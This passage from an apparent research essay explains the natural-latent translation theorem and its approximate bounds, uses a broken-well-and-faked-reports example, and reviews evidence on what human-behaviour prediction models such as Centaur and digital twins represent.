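The converse also holds. Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and she wants a guarantee that Bob's latent will determine hers whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use *X*₁, which mediates trivially because *X*₂ adds no information about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. So *X*₁ must determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use *X*₂, so *X*₂ must determine it too. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and hence natural, so no weaker condition on it would give the same guarantee.

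If both agents use natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, and the two carry the same information.

### Clinics and water sellers

When a village's well breaks, more people fall ill from drinking river water and more people buy water from sellers. Suppose you can tell whether the well works from either the clinic's records or the sellers' accounts, and that the two are independent given that fact. The well's condition is then a natural latent, and any model that fully explains why the two sets of records are correlated has to determine it. The model might have no variable that anyone would label "well", and its latent might describe only flows of money and medicine, but someone who knew the latent's value could still work out whether the well was broken.

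The report-only ontology fails this test. Among villages whose wells have good reports, some still have both more illness and higher water sales than others, and differences in the reports can't account for this.

Redundancy alone guarantees that the model contains the well's condition. If a drought also affected both illness and sales, the well's condition would no longer explain the whole connection between them. The model's latent variable would then have to account for the drought too, but we could still infer from it whether the well worked.

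The theorem also applies to networks that nobody designed to have latent variables. Suppose a network reads the clinic's records, summarizes them in its activations, and predicts the sellers' accounts perfectly from those activations alone. Once we know the activations, the records add no information about the accounts. The activations therefore mediate between the records and the accounts, so by the theorem they must determine the condition of the well.

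The result supports the argument from prediction when a model has to predict the villagers, because their clinic visits and water purchases are human behavior. It does not support the argument when the model predicts only donors who rely on a single report. In that case, the report itself mediates between the report and the donor's renewal, as *X*₁ did for Bob, but it does not determine whether the well works.

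Adding more records helps only if the well affects each of them separately. A contractor who fakes a good report might also forge a maintenance log to match. The two documents would then agree perfectly because both follow the story he decided to tell. The theorem would guarantee that a model of these documents contains his story, but not that it contains anything about the pump.

### Records that are sometimes wrong

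Real records contain errors, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. They measure the redundancy error by the entropy of *R* that remains after seeing one observable, and the mediation error by how far the observables are, in bits, from being independent given *M*. If ε_red is at least as large as each of the two redundancy errors, then

*H*(*R* | *M*) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, initially considering every bias equally likely. *R* is the median of the first batch, which shows whether most of those flips came up heads. The first batch determines *R* exactly, while knowing only the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Because the coin's bias mediates perfectly between the batches, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about *R*.

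Suppose 10 percent of the wells are broken, which gives 0.469 bits of uncertainty per well, and that each kind of record is wrong at the same rate for working and broken wells. The table shows the most uncertainty that a perfect mediator could leave. The last column is half that figure, because the best guess on a yes-or-no question has an error rate of at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits.

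| Error rate of each record | Uncertainty after one record | Most uncertainty a mediator can leave | Most wells misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.009 bits | 0.018 bits | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.056 bits | 0.112 bits | 5.6% |
| 10% | 0.258 bits | 0.469 bits (no guarantee) | 10% |

In the last row, the formula gives 0.516 bits, which is more than the total uncertainty and so rules nothing out. Someone who guessed that every well worked would also be wrong 10 percent of the time.

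Repeated records can restore the guarantee. If the clinic and the sellers each keep 11 monthly records, and each record has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of either set is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Each set then leaves less than 0.004 bits of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend treating 1,000 rolls of the die as two blocks of 500, which gives a much better bound than treating each roll as a separate observable.

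This works only if the well stays in the same condition for most of the year. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, part of a system's state persists while the rest keeps getting scrambled. The persistent part is approximately a natural latent between the system's earlier and later states. A pump breakdown that is repaired within a week may leave too little evidence to qualify as one.

The theorem therefore covers distinctions that last and leave several separate public traces, such as whether a bridge is standing or whether a person is alive. It doesn't cover a fraud with one well-kept record, a pain that someone never shows, or a promise broken once without witnesses. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post about the paper made the related point that people often care about things that data from typical sensors don't come close to determining. A model might still represent these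 things, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

### When the AI predicts better than people

The translation theorem assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to the two observables. The agents may have learned from different data and may disagree about everything else. But an AI that predicts better than people will often disagree with them about the observables too.

Two agents who disagree only modestly can have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that takes a million-bit message and produces an output of the same length. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the message, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either agent's mind. Yet the first agent's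 natural latent contains the entire message, while the second's contains nothing.

The post suggests several repairs. Constructing the latents differently, for example, reduces the gap in what they imply about the data from a million bits to about 100. A commenter doubted that the result was a defect, since a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers understand an entire system.

Deception produces this kind of disagreement. A donor who trusts the contractor expects good reports and healthy villagers to go together. An AI that has seen the clinic's records may know that they don't. We then can't apply the theorem to the reports and the clinic's records to connect the donor's concept of a well that works to anything in the AI.

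An engineer could partly get around this problem, because the central theorem concerns only one probability distribution. The engineer could leave out the donor's predictions and check whether the AI itself predicts that the clinic's records and the sellers' accounts will nearly always agree about the well. If it does, any latent the AI uses to explain both must determine what they agree on. The engineer would still need to know how to read the well's condition from each record. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proposes a similar fix, defining natural latents over the true distribution of events. In the discussion of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell also say that a version based on Solomonoff induction is robust to approximate agreement.

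### How to divide the evidence

The agents also have to agree on what counts as *X*₁ and *X*₂. Suppose two villages have wells that break independently. If *X*₁ contains both clinics' records and *X*₂ contains both villages' water sales, the condition of each well is redundant, and any mediator must determine it. If *X*₁ instead contains all the records from one village and *X*₂ all the records from the other, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are unrelated. A constant then mediates between them, so the theorem guarantees nothing about either well.

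The data are the same in both cases. A person can choose the first division after the fact, but the theorem applies only if the AI's latent explains the dependence across that division. A latent that explains some other pattern in the data may leave out the wells.

### Whether natural latents exist

Two observables have an exact natural latent only if their possible combinations of values fall into separate blocks, with the observables independent within each block. The natural latent is then the label of the block. Many pairs of observables don't meet this condition.

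*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this condition to work in information theory from the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner studied the largest variable that two people could each compute with certainty from their own data. If each person sees a copy of the same random bit, they can both compute that bit. If one copy has a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a new random bit, there is no longer any variable that both can compute with certainty, although the copies still share 0.955 bits of statistical information. Exact natural latents are just as fragile, so the theory needs its approximate version.

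A second post in the series, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), examines how good the approximation can be. It measures the redundancy errors slightly differently, by how much each observable adds about the latent once someone has seen the other. Writing *I* for shared information, the two errors for any latent *L* obey the rule

error₁ + error₂ = [*I*(*L*; *X*₁, *X*₂) − *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂)] + *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *L*).

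The term in brackets is how much more information *L* contains about the observables than they share with each other. The last term is the dependence that *L* leaves unexplained. When the observables follow a joint normal distribution and *L* explains all the dependence, each error approaches half a bit as the observables become more alike, and falls to zero only when they are identical.

A similar limit applies to the bias of a die. If Alice and Bob watch equally long runs of rolls, adding Bob's run to Alice's would double her data and halve the variance of her estimate. For long runs, this gives her about half a bit of information about the bias, however many rolls she has already seen.

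This need not be a serious problem for the distinctions people value, many of which are coarse. Carol can't determine her coin's exact bias from her batches of flips, but the batches nearly always give the same answer about whether most flips come up heads. Likewise, two sets of records may leave a pump's exact flow uncertain but lead to the same conclusion about whether it works. The bell-curve results also cover only a special case, and *Introduction*, the series' first post, acknowledges that the world doesn't match that case even approximately.

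Researchers have also asked whether a weaker condition would be enough. Temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose bumps, but neither reveals the exact temperature. If each gives nearly all the information about the temperature that the other does, there might be a coarser variable, such as "cold enough", that can be nearly determined from either one. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof in 2025 that such a variable always exists, but one step was invalid. The post now links to a new proof from August 2026. If that proof holds up, natural latents will be easier to find, because the weaker condition is easier to test in data.

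There is also indirect evidence that many ordinary concepts are at least close to natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of the possible meanings before hearing the word.

### From determining a distinction to reading it

Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the AI's latent contains the distinction, not that anyone can easily find it there. For example, Bob's latent could be the clinic's complete records.

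Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect a system to represent a natural latent. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to pass information through a narrow channel will tend to keep it and drop the rest. It also contains everything that is redundant, so a system that has to work when some of its inputs fail will tend to track it. These are intuitive arguments about what training favors and are not part of the proof.

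The theory also gives engineers a way to check what they find. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, if some of a network's activations mediate between two batches of die rolls, they must contain the die's bias, though they may contain other things too. If someone can also estimate those activations from either batch alone, they contain roughly nothing else about the rolls. If activations passed both tests exactly for a distinction with only two values, such as "works" and "broken", the engineer would only have to learn which value meant which.

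Finding such a variable is much harder than checking one. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that most everyday concepts will turn out to be structures built from several natural latents, but nobody has yet identified those structures. *The Plan*, a 2025 progress report, describes natural latents as a foothold for a future theory and says its authors now focus mainly on finding the next foothold.

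In the comments on their post, Wentworth and Lorell also discourage people from applying the results directly to language models. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026) gives one reason for caution: these models were trained mostly on text written by people, not on observations of the physical world. The natural latents of that text are whatever separate passages have in common. If ten newspapers repeat a contractor's report that a well works, their articles share the report, whether or not the well works.

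## What models trained to predict people keep and lose

Psychologists have recently trained language models on millions of choices that people made in experiments. These models come close to the predictor that the argument describes, so testing them can show which distinctions a real predictor keeps.

### Centaur

The best-known model trained to predict people is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a dataset of transcripts from 160 experiments with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. Each transcript gives one participant's instructions, then what she saw and chose at each step. Training scored the model only on its predictions of the choices.

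The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored the model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln *p* over all choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 means the model typically gave the person's choice a probability of *e*^(−0.44), or 64 percent.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialized psychological model |
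|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None |

Centaur beat the specialized models on new participants in all but one experiment. The comparison favored it somewhat, because the researchers fitted each specialized model with one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could use each participant's earlier choices in the transcript to adjust its predictions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) also criticizes the narrow range of models compared with Centaur.

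One part of the study supports the second premise directly. Participants saw four experts' ratings of two products and chose a product. Another AI system proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Among the choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not, the researchers found people choosing a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They revised the rule to weigh both considerations, and it then fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. So a model trained only to predict had kept a distinction the original rule missed, and that distinction affected people's choices.

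Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal states with brain scans of 94 people, each of whom had made 300 choices. Linear regressions predicted activity across the brain better from Centaur's states than from Llama's, although neither model had been trained on brain data. In a second comparison, with people who were reading sentences, Centaur's extra training improved predictions only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant in any single layer.

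The match with brain activity is weak evidence that Centaur represents any particular distinction. The researchers averaged the correlations over all brain regions and many choices, so a model could lose one distinction completely and score almost the same. They also reported that Centaur predicted choices well in a study of moral decisions, but they did not examine how it represented the moral differences between the options. They left the study of its internal features to future work.

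### Predicting without the instructions

People's choices depend on what they are trying to do. Someone looking for the best slot machine chooses differently from someone looking for the worst. If a model could predict choices better than its rivals without taking the participant's task into account, high accuracy in real systems would be poor evidence that they keep the distinctions humans value, even though the proof about perfect predictors would still hold.

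In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat specialized models even when the transcript did not describe any task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the participant's earlier choices. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the sequence of choices.

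In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best and altered the transcripts in three ways. They then compared Centaur's new predictions with the original participants' choices.

- With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks.
- With an order to always output the letter J in place of the instructions, it also beat them on all four.
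- With everything removed except the choices themselves, it beat them on two.

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But they also found that Centaur predicted significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

Removing the instructions is a weak test, because the rest of the transcript may reveal the task. Suppose participants repeatedly choose between a well with a good report and a well with a bad one. Half are choosing a well to drink from and pick the one with the good report 90 percent of the time. The others are choosing a well to repair and pick the one with the bad report 90 percent of the time. Without the instructions, a model can predict a participant's first choice no better than chance. If she picks the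 good report twice, the odds that she is choosing a well to drink from are 0.9² to 0.1², or 81 to 1. The model should then give a 0.89 probability that she will pick the good report again, compared with 0.90 if it had the instructions. It loses very little accuracy at that point, but only because it has inferred her goal from her earlier choices.

The order to output J is a flawed test for a different reason. The transcript then shows a participant pressing other keys, so a good predictor should expect her to keep ignoring the order. Only the first few choices, before the transcript contradicts the order, clearly test whether Centaur takes it into account. A better experiment would give the order to real participants and test whether Centaur predicts what they do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes the broader criticism that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd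 instructions and that its creators never tested it severely.

Results from transcripts that contain only choices are harder to dismiss, because a list of key presses reveals little about the task. People's choices do depend on their earlier ones, so a model that uses this pattern has learned something true about people. The objection is that on some tasks this pattern alone was enough to beat the specialized models, so beating them does not show that a model has kept anything else.

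Centaur's creators have not answered the criticism point by point. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they did not respond to its questions about a newer study challenging their results. Their closest published answer is in Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than a comparable model without the extra training, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence that Centaur had not merely memorized patterns from familiar experiments, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from using the instructions.

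### Removing what participants saw

The most thorough test so far used smaller models trained on the same data. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments in stages. For a choice with *k* options, random guessing scores ln *k*, so they measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

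*R* = (ln *k* − score with the altered transcript) / (ln *k* − score with the full transcript).

A value of 1 means that the model lost nothing, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing.

| What the transcript contained | Average *R* over eight models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of what participants saw and won | −0.12 |
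| Choices only | −0.26 |

(In the last two versions, the researchers also cut the instructions down to a list of the available responses.)

The models did not need most of the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found with Centaur, but they did need the details of what participants saw and won. Oh and Gobet attribute 76 percent of the total loss to those details and about 12 percent to the instructions. Choices alone were enough on the two tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average.

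The 76 percent probably overstates how much information the details carried. A model that merely lacked information could guess and score 0. These models scored below 0, so the altered transcripts must have led them to make confident mistakes, perhaps because the models had never trained on similar transcripts. Oh and Gobet did not run this test on Centaur itself, but their results make it unlikely that models of this kind predict people mainly by continuing a pattern of key presses.

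A further test shuffled earlier trials to check whether the models distinguished experiments where order matters from those where it doesn't. In one experiment, participants picked the odd one out of three objects, and each set of objects was unrelated to the last. Shuffling the earlier sets barely changed the models' predictions. In another, each offer of money depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. The models had therefore kept a difference between the two experiments that isn't explicit in any transcript.

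### Predicting a choice and making one

A model can also predict a change in someone's behavior without representing what caused it. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used a task in which the better-paying option switches partway through. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's next choice well from the previous ones, but when it had to make all the choices itself, it sometimes failed to adapt to the switch.

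The likely reason is that the learner's own choices reveal the switch. Once she has changed options, a model can predict her later choices just by repeating the new one. Similarly, a model with a record of a donor's canceled gifts can predict that she won't give again, even if it represents nothing about the broken well that made her stop. It would fail only to predict her first cancellation, which is a small share of its predictions.

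The evidence on this point is mixed. When Centaur's creators let it make its own choices in a gambling task, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* reports a gap between Centaur's predictions and its behavior in that task too. It also reports that a specialized model predicted people better than Centaur did on a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data.

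### Equal accuracy with different knowledge

Oh and Gobet's models illustrate that accuracy on familiar tasks is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. Eight of them, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on the experiments they had trained on, which means they typically gave the actual choice a probability of 58 to 60 percent. On 18 new experiments, their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, which corresponds to probabilities from about 45 percent down to 36 percent. The largest model in each family did best on these new experiments.

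All eight models had learned nearly everything this kind of training could teach them about the familiar experiments, but they differed greatly in what they could apply elsewhere. A larger model may have kept distinctions that the familiar experiments rarely rewarded, or it may just be better at working out a new task from its description. Either way, someone who looked only at the familiar experiments would have thought the models interchangeable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that interpreting such a model's performance requires examining its training data.

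Training that makes a language model more useful can also make it worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 26 million responses from 208,000 participants, and used it to compare *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. The further training nearly always made predictions worse. The effect was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations on average, but it has grown with newer models. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

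The losses were largest for language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, the assistants people use may be further from the ideal predictor than their base models. But a model that predicts people less well could still represent a distinction, such as which mistake a person is about to make, and no longer use it in its answers.

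### Averages and individuals

Suppose 1,000 donors receive good reports and 800 of them renew. A model that gives every donor an 80 percent chance of renewing predicts the total correctly, but it can't identify the 200 who will stop. If those 200 had heard a rumor about broken wells, the model doesn't distinguish donors who heard it from donors who didn't.

Researchers have run into this problem with *digital twins*, language models that answer questions as a particular person would, based on information about that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measured how closely the twins' answers matched those of the people they imitated, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Twins given rich information about each person scored 0.748, and twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random answers scored 0.629.

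A model can score high on such a scale without any information about individuals. If people's answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always answered 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's real ones is a better measure of how well the twins capture individuals, because it shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. The average correlation was only 0.197, so the twins' answers could account for about 4 percent of the variation between people. The detailed information improved the correlation, so the twins kept some individual differences, but not many.

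*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same with personality questionnaires. It tested how well models could predict people's scores from text those people had written, and separately checked the predictions for people with unusually low or high scores. Many models' predictions stayed close to what they would have predicted for an average person, which their low average error concealed. The most convincing evidence that a model could predict individuals' scores came from GPT-4, but only for some traits.

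The twins' answers also varied less than people's do. This can be reasonable in a forecast, because a forecaster who knows little about a donor should expect her to be fairly typical. If the available information has a correlation of *r* with people's answers, the linear forecasts with the smallest squared error vary only *r* times as much as the answers. With a correlation of 0.2, forecasts should have about a fifth of the real spread. But a twin's answers are supposed to be what the person would say, and a charity that surveyed twins might conclude that hardly any donors feel strongly about faked reports.

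Binz and colleagues tested individual prediction on a much larger scale with Psych-201. They began each transcript with a short interview giving facts such as the participant's age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses. The interviews changed prediction accuracy by at most 0.02 standard deviations. They didn't help even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behavior.

The models may still represent age despite that result. The transcripts also contained the participant's earlier choices, and after 50 choices typical of a child, a line stating that the participant is eight may not improve a model's predictions. Testing only the first few choices would help to show whether the models can't use the stated age or whether the earlier choices make it redundant.

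### Broad categories and finer differences

Limited memory gives both people and models a reason to drop details. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how the two compress meaning, and gives the example of someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground. She may remember only "big scary dog near kids", forgetting the breed and color but keeping what matters if she has children.

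A model that compresses information for a purpose other than predicting people might retain a dog's breed but lose whether the dog is dangerous. It could still sort dogs from cats exactly as people do, so a test of broad categories would not reveal the loss. Similarly, grouping wells, pumps and taps together shows only that a model shares the human category. A separate test is needed to determine whether it distinguishes a working well from a broken one. *From Tokens to Thoughts* cautions that its measures of how compactly a model arranges concepts do not capture every aspect of human abstraction.

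### Why a distinction might be missing

Suppose researchers train a model on donors' records and find that it makes the same forecast for working and broken wells when both have good reports. This could happen for at least three reasons.

The model may have had too little data. With the audits described earlier, broken wells lower renewals by only 3 percentage points, and a learner would need thousands of cases to detect this. If too little data is the reason, adding cases should make the forecasts diverge, but the added cases have to be of the right kind. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of participants, their largest model improved by less each time (0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008). They always used the same 160 experiments and did not test whether a wider range of experiments would help more. Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 tracks the same person across experiments,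 so a model trained on them can't learn how someone's behavior in one situation predicts their behavior in the next.

The test may also allow the model a shortcut. If the records include each donor's latest renewals, the model may be able to infer from them which donors have learned of a failure, and the condition of the well then adds almost nothing to its predictions. Researchers can check this by withholding the renewals and giving the model only the condition of the well and whether an auditor exposed it. The same approach would help settle the dispute over Centaur. Researchers could give two groups of people the same choices with opposite instructions, withhold their earlier choices from the model, and see whether it predicts the difference between the groups. If it does, the original test was too easy to show what the model had learned.

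Finally, the difference may not affect what people do, as with the wells when there are no audits. In that case, neither more records of the same kind nor a cleverer test of the model would help. Researchers would instead have to tell some people the truth and record what they do.

Psychology experiments are especially likely to hide differences in this way, because a transcript contains only what the participant saw and did. Suppose participants in a bargaining game believe they are playing against another person, but a program is choosing the moves. Many would care if they found out. But if the program plays as a person would and nobody tells them, their transcripts will look the same as those from a game against a person, and a model cannot learn the difference from them.
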